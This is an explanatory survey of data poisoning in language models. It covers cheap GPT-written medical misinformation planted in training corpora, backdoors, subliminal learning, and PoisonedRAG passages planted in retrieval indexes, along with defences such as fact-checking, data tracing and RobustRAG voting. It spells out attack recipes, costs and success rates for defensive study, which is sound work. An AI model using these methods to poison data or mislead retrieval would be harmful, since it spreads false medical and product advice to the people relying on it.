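The corpus was the Pile, which combines 22 collections. The team searched it for 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They then sorted the collections by how easily someone could plant false text in them if a developer compiled them again today. The table shows how they sorted some of the collections.

| Collection | Label | The team's reason |
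|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts and articles | stable | The US National Library of Medicine regulates them |
| Wikipedia | stable | Volunteers police the edits |
| Books3 | stable | Members of a private book-sharing site vote on uploads |
| Project Gutenberg | stable | Nobody can alter a book from before 1919 |
| Common Crawl | vulnerable | Many of its websites have unverified origins |
| StackExchange, HackerNews | vulnerable | Anyone can comment |
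| GitHub | vulnerable | Any user can upload files |

PubMed supplied most mentions of the 60 topics. The seven vulnerable collections supplied 27.4%, according to *data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and llms*, market-intelligence company Amplyfi's summary of the study.

The labels describe how exposed a source is to tampering, not how accurate it is. Project Gutenberg is labeled stable, even though a medical handbook from 1890 may give dangerous advice. Wikipedia's label is debatable, since the team acknowledges that a well-timed edit could end up in a snapshot.

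Newer corpora rely heavily on open sources. Based on the token counts in *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), Common Crawl, GitHub and Reddit supply about 97% of Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo 2 models, and Semantic Scholar papers supply 2%. Graf and colleagues note that the large corpora DCLM and FineWeb come entirely from Common Crawl. These figures cover all text, and open sources probably supply a smaller share of the medical text.

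### Two thousand articles about vaccines

The team used GPT-3.5-turbo to write articles that resembled research papers but gave harmful advice. Writing 50,000 of them, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100. The team produced 150,000 within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. At 5,000 per topic, these covered 30 of the 60 topics, and the other 30 served as controls.

In the first experiment, the team trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31 billion tokens each. They trained one only on the Pile, and for the other six they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text with false articles. Clinicians then judged whether each model's completions of short prompts, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment" or "risks", were harmful. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the targeted topics. They also produced more of it about medical topics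 the team hadn't targeted, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report.

The team also looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that would affect a model, using models with 4 billion parameters trained on 105 billion tokens of text. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens with about 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which would have cost a few dollars, was enough to cause a statistically significant rise in harmful answers. Futurism quotes the paper's figure of "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", which could mean a relative increase or one in percentage points.

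That is eight times the 250 documents in Souly's experiment, but false claims about vaccines have to compete with a lot of accurate text. If the required share stays the same in larger corpora, poisoning *Olmo 3*'s training corpus would take about 99,000 articles, which would still cost less than $200 to write. Alber and colleagues added their articles during training, so they didn't test whether any would get past a crawler and its filters.

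The team tried three repairs: prompting the model to follow evidence-based medicine, giving it related PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. However, these models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two repairs might work better on an assistant that has been.

### Why exam scores barely changed

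Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that the poisoned models did as well as the clean one on standard benchmarks. These included MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from medical board exams, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts.

One reason is that few exam questions cover the poisoned topics, so the damage barely affects the overall score, as with Dahme's truck recordings. Suppose 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions are about vaccines. Getting all 12 wrong would lower the model's score by at most 0.9 percentage points, which is less than the score's statistical uncertainty of about 1.3 points.

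The test format also hides damage. A multiple-choice test measures which of a few options the model prefers, whereas the clinicians judged its free-form text. PubMedQA supplies the relevant abstract with each question, so the model depends less on what it learned in training. Models this small are probably close to guessing on many board-exam questions, so their scores have little room to fall.

Larger models show the same pattern. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data, scored about the same on three medical benchmarks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and another on matching true statements. On MMLU, a broad knowledge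 test with 14,042 questions, the poisoned copy scored 0.31 points lower than the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

Direct questions revealed much more. Eight models, each trained on 1,000 false statements per country, preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time on average. A developer who suspects a particular false claim should therefore ask the model about it.

But poisoning may have affected a model even if it answers a direct question correctly. Tian and Rizoiu also devised a game in which a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. After 500 false statements per country, their smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which poisoning changed the program's pick from the true capital to the false one.

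### Matching claims to a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers before anyone relies on them. Their program uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two concepts and the relation between them. The graph, BIOS, holds 416,302 facts about 21,706 concepts, which software extracted from PubMed.

1. GPT-4 reads the answer and rewrites each medical claim in the graph's format, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache".
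2. An embedding model finds the concepts and relation in the graph that are closest in meaning, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks up whether the graph contains the resulting fact.
4. If the claim is negative, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the program looks up the positive version and reverses the result. It needs this step because the graph contains almost no negative facts.
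5. The program flags the answer if a claim has no support.

The program flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages in the team's test, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. The paper's supplement doesn't list the false-alarm rate, but these three figures determine it. If *h* is the share of passages that were harmful, the errors consist of missed harmful passages and false alarms:

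0.219 = 0.081*h* + 0.919*h* × (0.197 / 0.803)

This gives *h* ≈ 0.71. Only 29% of the passages were harmless, and the program flagged about 56% of those. The table applies the same error rates to text that is mostly harmless.

| Per 1,000 passages | In the test | If 1% were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 715 | 10 |
| Harmful passages flagged | 657 | 9 |
| Harmless passages | 285 | 990 |
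| Harmless passages flagged | 161 | about 560 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 1.6% |

A hospital that checks a few answers a day might tolerate this, but for a developer screening a training corpus in which far less than 1% of documents may be poisoned, nearly every flag would be a false alarm.

GPT-4 can misread claims in real text, and the graph lacks many true facts. These are bigger problems than the matching step. In a simulation with 100,000 claims, some taken directly from the graph and others scrambled to make them false, the program was 99.4% accurate. The simulation couldn't reveal missing facts, because all its true claims came from the graph. The graph can also contain errors, since a fraudulent paper in PubMed could make a false claim look accepted.

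Some harmful advice, such as a wrong dose, doesn't fit the format. "Ibuprofen may treat headache" is true whether the answer recommends two tablets or twenty. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem in Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists, but police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. A check of the number alone would find 183 in the police statement and miss the error. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

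### A drug newer than the graph

In January 2025, US regulators approved suzetrigine, a new kind of painkiller, for acute pain. The BIOS graph comes from a 2022 paper, so it presumably lacks this use of the drug. If a model correctly answered that suzetrigine may treat acute pain, the program would follow the steps above and look for the nearest concept in the graph. If that concept were an older painkiller, the claim would pass by accident. Otherwise, the program would find no support and flag a true answer.

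The program could, however, accept the false claim that suzetrigine does not treat acute pain. It would again find no support for the positive version and reverse the result. An attacker who wanted to discredit a new treatment could therefore benefit from the gap in the graph.

FAITH, the fact-checking program in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), instead labels claims with unknown terms "unverifiable" and leaves them out of the score. This avoids flagging the true claim about suzetrigine, but false claims about the drug also go unchecked.

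If no single fact connects two concepts, FAITH scores the shortest chain of facts between them, so it can use graphs with fewer direct links. The team ran it on UMLS, a much larger graph that Alber and colleagues had rejected because it recognised only about 11% of true claims. FAITH's scores agreed fairly well with clinicians' ratings (a correlation of 0.70). It was less reliable at finding the worst claim in an answer, with 65% precision and 59% recall against the claims clinicians had marked. FAITH also depends on the graph's coverage, since deleting a fifth of the concepts made its results worse.

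### Using source records to choose what to check

Fact-checking a whole corpus would produce many false alarms, so a developer could use source records to decide where to start. In the Pile, the vulnerable collections contain about a quarter of the medical mentions. Within Common Crawl, however, every page has the same source label, so the label doesn't distinguish a health ministry's vaccine advice from a supplement shop's false claims.

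Recording the full web address would separate those two pages, but not a hospital's article from a stranger's comment below it. Graf and colleagues point out that current filters mostly judge whole documents. They suggest three defences, which they didn't test: treating comments separately, lowering the weight of pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added comments.

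Excluding the open web would remove most of the risk from anonymous authors, but also a lot of useful text. Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) report in *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet* that PubMed has only about 10 billion tokens, so they extracted another 25 billion tokens of medical text from a general corpus. Each of the 11.5 million documents has a label for its source collection and scores from a language model for relevance, factual detail and safety.

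The factual score is weak evidence that a document is true. Of the documents, 68% got full marks, but the clinicians who reviewed a sample of 60 didn't check this score because factual detail is hard to judge without reference material. They did check relevance and safety, and the language model missed a few texts that another reviewer considered unsafe. The fake research papers in Alber's experiment might well score highly for factual detail.

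Other developers favour trusted sources or medical vocabulary. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a medical model trained on over a trillion tokens from more than 200 authoritative sources, and on web pages that other models scored for quality. The developers could vouch for the origin of the first group, but the scores for the web pages have the same weakness as those in TheBlueScrubs. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) found that the density of medical terms was a better guide than educational quality when choosing web text for a French medical model. A filter based on term density would favour a fake research paper, because it is full of medical terms.

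Expert review of an entire training corpus is impractical and prohibitively expensive, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, but it can work for fine-tuning data. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), researchers rated only 27.68% of the answers in HealthCareMagic-100k, a public set of medical conversations, as relatively safe. They had software revise 25,000 answers and clinicians review the results, to create a trusted set for choosing further training data. Nobody is known to have poisoned the original dataset, so a search for suspicious contributors would probably have missed most of the unsafe answers.

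## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data

A developer who can't screen a whole corpus may discover poisoned data only when the trained model makes a strange mistake. They can then narrow the search to the data that caused that mistake.

To trace a model's mistake back to its training data, an investigator must have seen the mistake and have access to the data. Sometimes nobody sees the mistake, because a tester would have to guess a backdoor's trigger, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains. *ToxScreen* points out that someone checking an open model may not have the data, and that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned part.

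### Ruling out innocent data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (*Poison Forensics*, 2022) built a tool that traces errors by image and malware classifiers back to poisoned training data. Suppose a bicycle shop's classifier labels a photo of a flimsy lock "secure" because the lock has a yellow sticker on it. The tool needs the photo, the false label, the model and all the training data, and it finds the poisoned data by elimination.

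1. For each training photo, the tool calculates how the weights in the model's last layer would have to change for the model to give every label the same probability. Photos with similar effects on the model need similar changes.
2. It sorts the photos into two groups according to these changes.
3. It makes the model "unlearn" one group by training it briefly to give every label the same probability on those photos, while keeping its answers on all the others.
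4. It runs the altered model on the photo of the flimsy lock. If the model is at least as confident in the false label as before, the tool clears the group.
5. It splits the remaining photos again and repeats the test until it can't clear any more. The photos left over are the suspects.

In one test, the original model gave the false label a probability of about 91% (converted from the paper's average losses). Unlearning a clean group of training photos raised that probability to 98%, and unlearning a poisoned group cut it to 0.1%. The tool tests groups because one poisoned photo among thousands has too little effect to measure.

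The table shows one test for each of the six attacks. Precision is the share of flagged items that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the tool flagged. Each row is an average over 1,000 traces.

| Attack | Training items | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square, false labels | 1,281,167 images | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Optimised patch, false labels | 2,622,000 faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
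| Real eyeglasses, false labels | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope: faint changes, true labels | 50,000 images | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Witches' Brew: faint changes, true labels | 50,000 images | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Altered malware features, true labels | 600,000 files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The times are for one graphics processor of the period. For comparison, the team adapted four existing defences to trace attacks. Two worked well against the square and the patch, but against the eyeglasses one had a precision of 43% and the other found nothing.

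Attackers who knew about the tool could make it less accurate, but only by weakening their own attack. In the test with the optimised patch, 10,000 extra images designed to make the groups harder to separate reduced precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack then worked only 21% of the time. The drop in precision is larger than the "less than 4%" given in the paper's overview.

These results don't carry over directly to language models. The attacks with false labels poisoned a tenth of the training data, a far larger share than in Souly's experiment, where 250 documents were enough. Nobody knows whether two-way sorting would isolate 250 documents among 260 million. Step 3 also uses all the training data each time, which is practical for a million photos but not for trillions of tokens.

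The tool identifies training items, so the shop needs reliable provenance records to find out who supplied them. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a failure that makes the tool flag an innocent supplier's data, and they want a person to confirm any finding before anyone acts on it. Even without such an attack, 99.1% precision on the 1.28 million images means that the tool wrongly flags more than 1,000 of them.

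*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models that many participants train together, each keeping its own data. The investigator looks for malicious participants instead of bad files.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training example contributed to one answer. It does so by calculating how the model's loss on a test case would change if the example had counted slightly more in training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts something, so a low loss on a false answer means that the model is likely to give it. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which uses the method to reduce toxic output, traces it to work by Koh and Liang. The formula is:

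influence(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

- *z* is the training example, and *t* is the test case, here a prompt together with the false answer.
- ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*. It is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased.
- ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ is the same kind of list for the test case. The ᵀ means that it is multiplied into the rest of the formula entry by entry and the results are added up.
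- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly each gradient entry changes when each weight changes, averaged over all the training data. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into the amount by which the weights would actually move.

A negative score means that more weight on *z* would make the false answer more likely, so the examples with the most negative scores are the suspects. Dividing the score by −*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, estimates how the loss would change if the developer removed *z*.

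For example, a model might have a single weight, which estimates how many minutes a lock resists a thief. It trains on 100 reports by minimising half the squared error, so the weight ends up at their average, say 10 minutes. The shop wants to know which reports push the model towards a false answer of 30 minutes. The gradient for that answer is 10 − 30 = −20, and the Hessian is 1. A planted report of 30 minutes also has a gradient of −20, so its influence is −(−20) × (−20) = −400. Removing the report would therefore raise the loss on the false answer by an estimated 400/100 = 4. Recalculating the average without the report gives an actual rise of 4.06. An honest report of 9 minutes has an influence of +20, so removing it would make the false answer slightly more likely.

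For large models the exact calculation is impossible because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. A model with 7 billion weights would need a table of 49 billion billion numbers. Gradients are also too large to store easily. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the storage for full gradients of a 7-billion-weight model at 25.1 GB, which is about the size of a single gradient. Researchers therefore compress the gradients, calculate them for only a small set of weights, or leave out the Hessian and compare gradients directly.

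The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that a small change in one example moves the weights smoothly. Neither assumption is reliably true of neural networks. Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on a backdoor in a small image classifier and got less than 69% precision and recall. On the set of 1.28 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

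### Planted examples in language-model data

Li and colleagues tested several of these approximations on language models, using planted examples whose positions they knew. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on small datasets containing harmful answers, a backdoor or false facts, such as "the chemical symbol for silver is Na". After training, the backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered prompts, and the models repeated the false facts in 78% to 87% of tests.

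For each bad answer, the team then ranked the training examples by their estimated influence. The table shows the share of the top 100 that were planted examples for Llama 2. LESS approximates influence by comparing compressed gradients, and RepT is the team's own method.

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | False fact about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence function | 5.6% | 5.3% | 34.7% |
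| LESS | 42.5% | 8.5% | 17.7% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.9% |

The influence function was hardly better than chance at finding the harmful answers and the backdoor. According to Li and colleagues, one reason is that short answers produce large gradients, so an example's length can matter more than its content. The backdoor was especially hard to find because the poisoned and clean examples were nearly alike.

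RepT uses the model's internal representation of a text, the list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes for each token. It combines the representation at the end of the prompt with the direction in which that representation would have to change to make the model begin the given answer. It ranks training examples by how closely their combined lists resemble that of the bad answer. RepT can also mark the words responsible, and in the silver test it marked the "Na" in the training examples.

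RepT was also much faster, tracing harmful answers in 22 minutes compared with 20 hours for the influence function. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the influence function ran out of memory, while RepT finished in five hours. Of the 100 training examples RepT ranked highest on that model, 98.5% were planted.

RepT's success may be partly due to how it was tested. In the backdoor experiment, the failing prompt and the planted examples contained the same trigger, which made the examples unusually easy to find for a method that looks for similarity. The main experiments also measured only whether RepT found the planted examples, not whether removing the examples it ranked highest would fix the model. *IF-GUIDE* cites earlier studies in which influence functions beat methods based on similar representations, so the best method probably depends on the kind of poison.

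These datasets contained at most 5,000 examples. At the rate of the 22-minute trace, RepT would take about 80 years on the same equipment to process the 9.7 billion web documents that remained in the *Olmo 3* pipeline after deduplication. A developer could divide the work among many machines, but RepT makes more sense for fine-tuning data or a shortlist from a larger corpus.

Developers can use similar scores before anything has gone wrong. *SCOUT* (2025) trains a temporary classifier on part of a fine-tuning dataset, measures which words push it unusually strongly towards one label, and removes the suspicious examples. The developer then trains the real model on the rest. The check made one fine-tuning run take 19% to 32% longer. Because it looks for individual words, it is better suited to finding trigger words than false claims in ordinary language.

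### Searching for exact text

Searching the corpus for the model's own words is much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for a family of open language models. For the largest model, it searches all the training data, 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

The search is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up a phrase, the program goes to the place in the index where the phrase would belong. The longest match in the corpus is always next to that place. The program repeats this from every starting point in the answer and keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them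 by how well they fit the prompt and the answer.

Suppose a chatbot claims that a certain lock "has never been opened without its key". OLMoTrace could find the hobbyist's page that contains these words, along with its web address. The shop would then know that the wording was in the training data and where it came from, which an influence score alone doesn't show.

But the match doesn't prove that the page caused the answer. The model may have learned the claim from many other pages that word it differently. Liu and colleagues say users shouldn't interpret the matching documents as causes of the answer or evidence for it. Influence functions are designed to estimate causes, but Liu and colleagues consider them unworkable for trillions of tokens.

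A failed search proves equally little, because a model can repeat a false claim in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name broke the matching text into short pieces that many other documents also contained. OLMoTrace did better than the other method on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable.

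Backdoors are also hard to trace with OLMoTrace, because it looks for training text that matches the model's answer, while the trigger is in the prompt. If the poison makes the model produce gibberish, the answer may not match anything. An investigator with access to the index could instead search for unusual phrases from the prompt, then apply a slower method such as RepT to the documents that contain them.

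### Removing the suspects and repairing the model

After a trace, the developer should quarantine the suspect training examples rather than delete them, because some will be clean and the rest are evidence of how the poison got in. If they all came from one supplier or user account, the developer should hold back everything else from that source until someone has examined it.

This doesn't change the trained model, so he also has to retrain or repair it. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which uses influence functions to find and remove poison, says the ideal repair would produce a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the bad data. However, *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that even full retraining fails if some poison remains in the dataset.

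If an attacker plants 10,000 documents and the trace finds 97% of them, the 300 it misses are still more than the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly's experiment, so the retrained model could have the same backdoor. Shan and colleagues found that the images their tool missed in the eyeglasses test were weak poison, since removing them reduced the attack's success by only 0.08%. But they left all the other poisoned images in place for that test, so it doesn't show whether the missed images would be harmless on their own.

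Unlearning adjusts the model's existing weights to cancel the effect of the suspect data, which takes less computation than retraining. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for developers who have identified only part of the poison. It reduced the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it was based on. *MUBox* (2025) compared several unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that their success varied greatly with the type of attack, even assuming that the developer had identified all the poison. One method failed to preserve the model's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

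The developer should then test the repaired model on prompts with the exact trigger. If none of 300 prompts produces the bad behaviour, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the behaviour would appear at least once in 95% of such tests.

He should also test inputs that are close to the trigger, such as the same phrase with a word changed, in case the repair has blocked only the exact wording. But normal answers to these inputs don't prove that the backdoor is gone. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned model further on clean data, it went back to answering near-triggers normally long before the backdoor had faded. They note that this makes a backdoor planted early in training harder to detect. Finally, he should try ordinary prompts to check whether the repair has damaged the rest of the model.

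### Poison in data that look harmless

A reviewer who reads the suspect training examples will sometimes find nothing wrong with them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts how a "teacher" model was told to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and then asked to continue lists of numbers. The lists didn't mention cats, but a second model fine-tuned on them sometimes began its answer with "Purrfect!" or named the cat as its favourite animal.

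Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The effect may be less general than it first appeared. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But that paper focuses on open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models.

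Most of the checks described so far would miss such data. The lists of numbers can have a valid signature, and they contain no false claims to check. A text search for the word "cat" would find nothing in them. An influence score might flag the lists, but a reviewer couldn't confirm the result by reading them.

Studies suggest that filtering the data isn't enough. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that many defences remain largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal, and recommends combining several kinds of defence. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that none of the data filters they tried reliably stopped a related kind of poison in fine-tuning data. They recommend combining provenance records with audits of both the dataset and the trained model. *AI Integrity* (2026) adds that an insider could secretly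 replace a filter with a less accurate one, so a developer should sign the filter's code as well as the data.

Clean data can complicate tracing too. Clarke and colleagues found that clean lists of numbers strengthened a backdoor, and they saw the same pattern in an image classifier. If clean examples help a model learn a backdoor, unlearning those examples might weaken it, and a tool like Shan's could flag them as suspect. The examples would be part of the cause, even though whoever supplied them did nothing wrong.

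A record of which model generated the data can help even when inspecting the text turns up nothing. According to *AI Integrity*, subliminal learning works only if the teacher and the student come from the same base model. A developer with such a record can check whether they do and, if so, use data from another source or test the trained model more thoroughly. Different base models don't guarantee safety, though, because Draganov and colleagues found that a related effect also passed between model families.

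If a teacher model later turns out to be compromised, the developer can use the record to find and quarantine every dataset it generated, without having to recognise anything suspicious in the text. The developer can store this information in the same signed records that document cropping and filtering. It should include the model's version as well as its name, and also the full prompt, because in the cat experiment the obsession came from the teacher's instructions. A dishonest supplier could still falsify the version or the prompt. Web pages that people wrote with a chatbot usually have no such record.

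## PoisonedRAG: a few planted passages in a retrieval index

An attacker who can add text to a retrieval index doesn't need to influence a model's training, because the system will put that text into the model's prompt. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured how little text such an attack needs. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and researchers were still using its attack to test new defences in 2026.

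### Two conditions

Suppose a lock maker wants the bicycle shop's assistant to recommend his weak lock whenever a customer asks which lock to buy for a high-theft city. He gets a passage into the shop's index, perhaps through a website that the shop's crawler visits. According to Zou and colleagues, the passage must meet two conditions. To meet the retrieval condition, its embedding must be close enough to the question's for the system to select it. To meet the generation condition, it must lead a model that reads it to give the answer the attacker wants.

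Meeting only one of these conditions usually isn't enough. The system retrieved planted passages that only repeated the question every time, but the model gave the false answer to just 2% to 6% of questions. Passages that only stated the false claim succeeded on 57% to 100% of questions, depending on the index. In two of the three indexes, the system often failed to retrieve them.

Each planted passage therefore combines text that resembles the question with about 30 words that state the false answer as fact. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the first part is the question itself, which defenders can look for.

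### Five passages among millions

The team attacked three indexes, two built from Wikipedia and one (MS-MARCO) from web pages. For each index they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages per question, and the system gave the model the five passages closest to the question. The table shows the results for attackers who don't know the retriever.

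| Index | Passages | Correct without attack | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 89–96% |

The eight models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023 or earlier. The scoring also slightly favours the attacker, because it counts any output containing the false answer as a success. In one such output, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams had composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber. When the researchers judged GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

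The attack plants only five passages among millions, but the size of the index hardly matters because the model reads only the five passages that the system retrieves. In these tests, between 89% and 100% of the retrieved passages were planted. The instructions also told the model to answer from the passages, so it was mostly following instructions. In a further test on a Wikipedia index with 21 million passages, the attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

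To see how much the proportion matters, the team varied the number of planted passages among the five that the model read.

| Planted among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With a single planted passage alongside four clean ones, the attack still succeeded on about half the questions. It was less effective against an agent that searches the index several times before answering. With five planted passages per question, it succeeded against that agent 52% to 72% of the time.

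An operator who only measures general accuracy would be unlikely to notice the planted passages. The team asked 1,000 other questions, and the system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of them, but none of the answers changed.

The researchers added the passages to their own copies of the indexes, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to add them to someone else's. They suggest that editing a few Wikipedia articles would be enough to plant the passages in an index built from Wikipedia.

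### Four simple screens

Zou and colleagues tried four inexpensive defences, each of which relies on a different assumption about the attacker.

A perplexity filter relies on planted text reading badly. In PoisonedRAG, GPT-4 wrote the false claims in fluent prose, and a filter strict enough to catch most of the planted passages also rejected a large share of the clean ones. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the paper reports calculating perplexity with cl100k_base, a tokenizer. A tokenizer only splits text into tokens, and calculating perplexity requires a language model. The general result is still plausible, given how fluent the passages were.

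Removing duplicates helps only if the attacker plants the same text repeatedly. PoisonedRAG tested this defense by computing the SHA-256 hash of every passage and deleting exact copies. The attack's success rates did not change, because GPT-4 had worded each planted passage differently.

One defense is to reword the question before searching, on the assumption that the planted passages fit only the original wording. PoisonedRAG tested this by having GPT-4 write five new versions of each question. Attack success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The benefit is modest, which suggests that the attack can work even though the lock maker can't know exactly how a customer will phrase the question.

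Fetching more passages as a defense relies on the attacker having planted only a few, so that clean passages outnumber them. With 50 passages in the prompt and five of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, got higher rates with the same numbers of passages and GPT-3.5: 67% on Natural Questions, 87% on HotpotQA and 64% on MS-MARCO. One likely reason the attack still works is that lower-ranked passages are less relevant. Forty-five clean passages about bicycles don't help much if only two of them recommend a lock and all five planted ones name the same lock. A longer prompt also takes more computation to process, and the attacker can respond by planting more passages.

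### Letting each passage vote

When the model reads all the passages together, one persuasive passage can override the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which limits that passage's influence by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

1. The system retrieves, say, ten passages.
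2. The model answers the question ten times, each time reading only one passage. If the passage doesn't help, it answers "I don't know".
3. The system combines the ten answers, in the simplest case by majority vote.

Each planted passage can now corrupt only one of the ten answers. If three of the shop's ten passages are planted and recommend the weak lock, the result depends on what the seven clean passages contain.

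| Answers from the seven clean passages | Strong lock | Weak lock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 strong lock | 7 | 3 | strong lock wins |
| 4 strong lock, 3 "I don't know" | 4 | 3 | strong lock wins |
| 3 strong lock, 4 "I don't know" | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 4 strong lock, 3 weak lock | 4 | 6 | weak lock wins |

A majority of clean passages therefore isn't always enough, because those that don't answer the question add no votes against the planted answer. If the system retrieves only five passages and all five are planted, as in most of Zou's main experiment, no voting method can help.

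Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. For short answers, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each response and discards the rare ones. It counts each keyword once per response, so a planted passage can't raise a keyword's count by repeating it. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. For longer answers, the system adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when it reads each passage separately, so each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

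With one planted PoisonedRAG passage among ten, RobustRAG reduced attack success from 37–86% to at most 15%. Without an attack, accuracy on short questions usually stayed within a few points of the undefended system's, but it fell seven points in one setting. Biography quality fell by 1 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

### What a certificate guarantees

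Passing tests against known attacks doesn't prove that a defence will stop a new one, so Xiang and colleagues also calculate certificates. For a given question and number of planted passages, a certificate proves that the answer will be correct whatever those passages contain and however high they rank, even if the attacker knows the whole defence.

For majority voting, the winning answer is safe if

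*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *k*′

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the votes that the clean passages give to the winner and the runner-up, and *k*′ is the number of planted passages. The attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up. With three planted passages, four clean votes for the strong lock and none for any other are enough, because 4 is greater than 3. If three clean passages recommend the weak lock, the lead is only 1 and there is no certificate.

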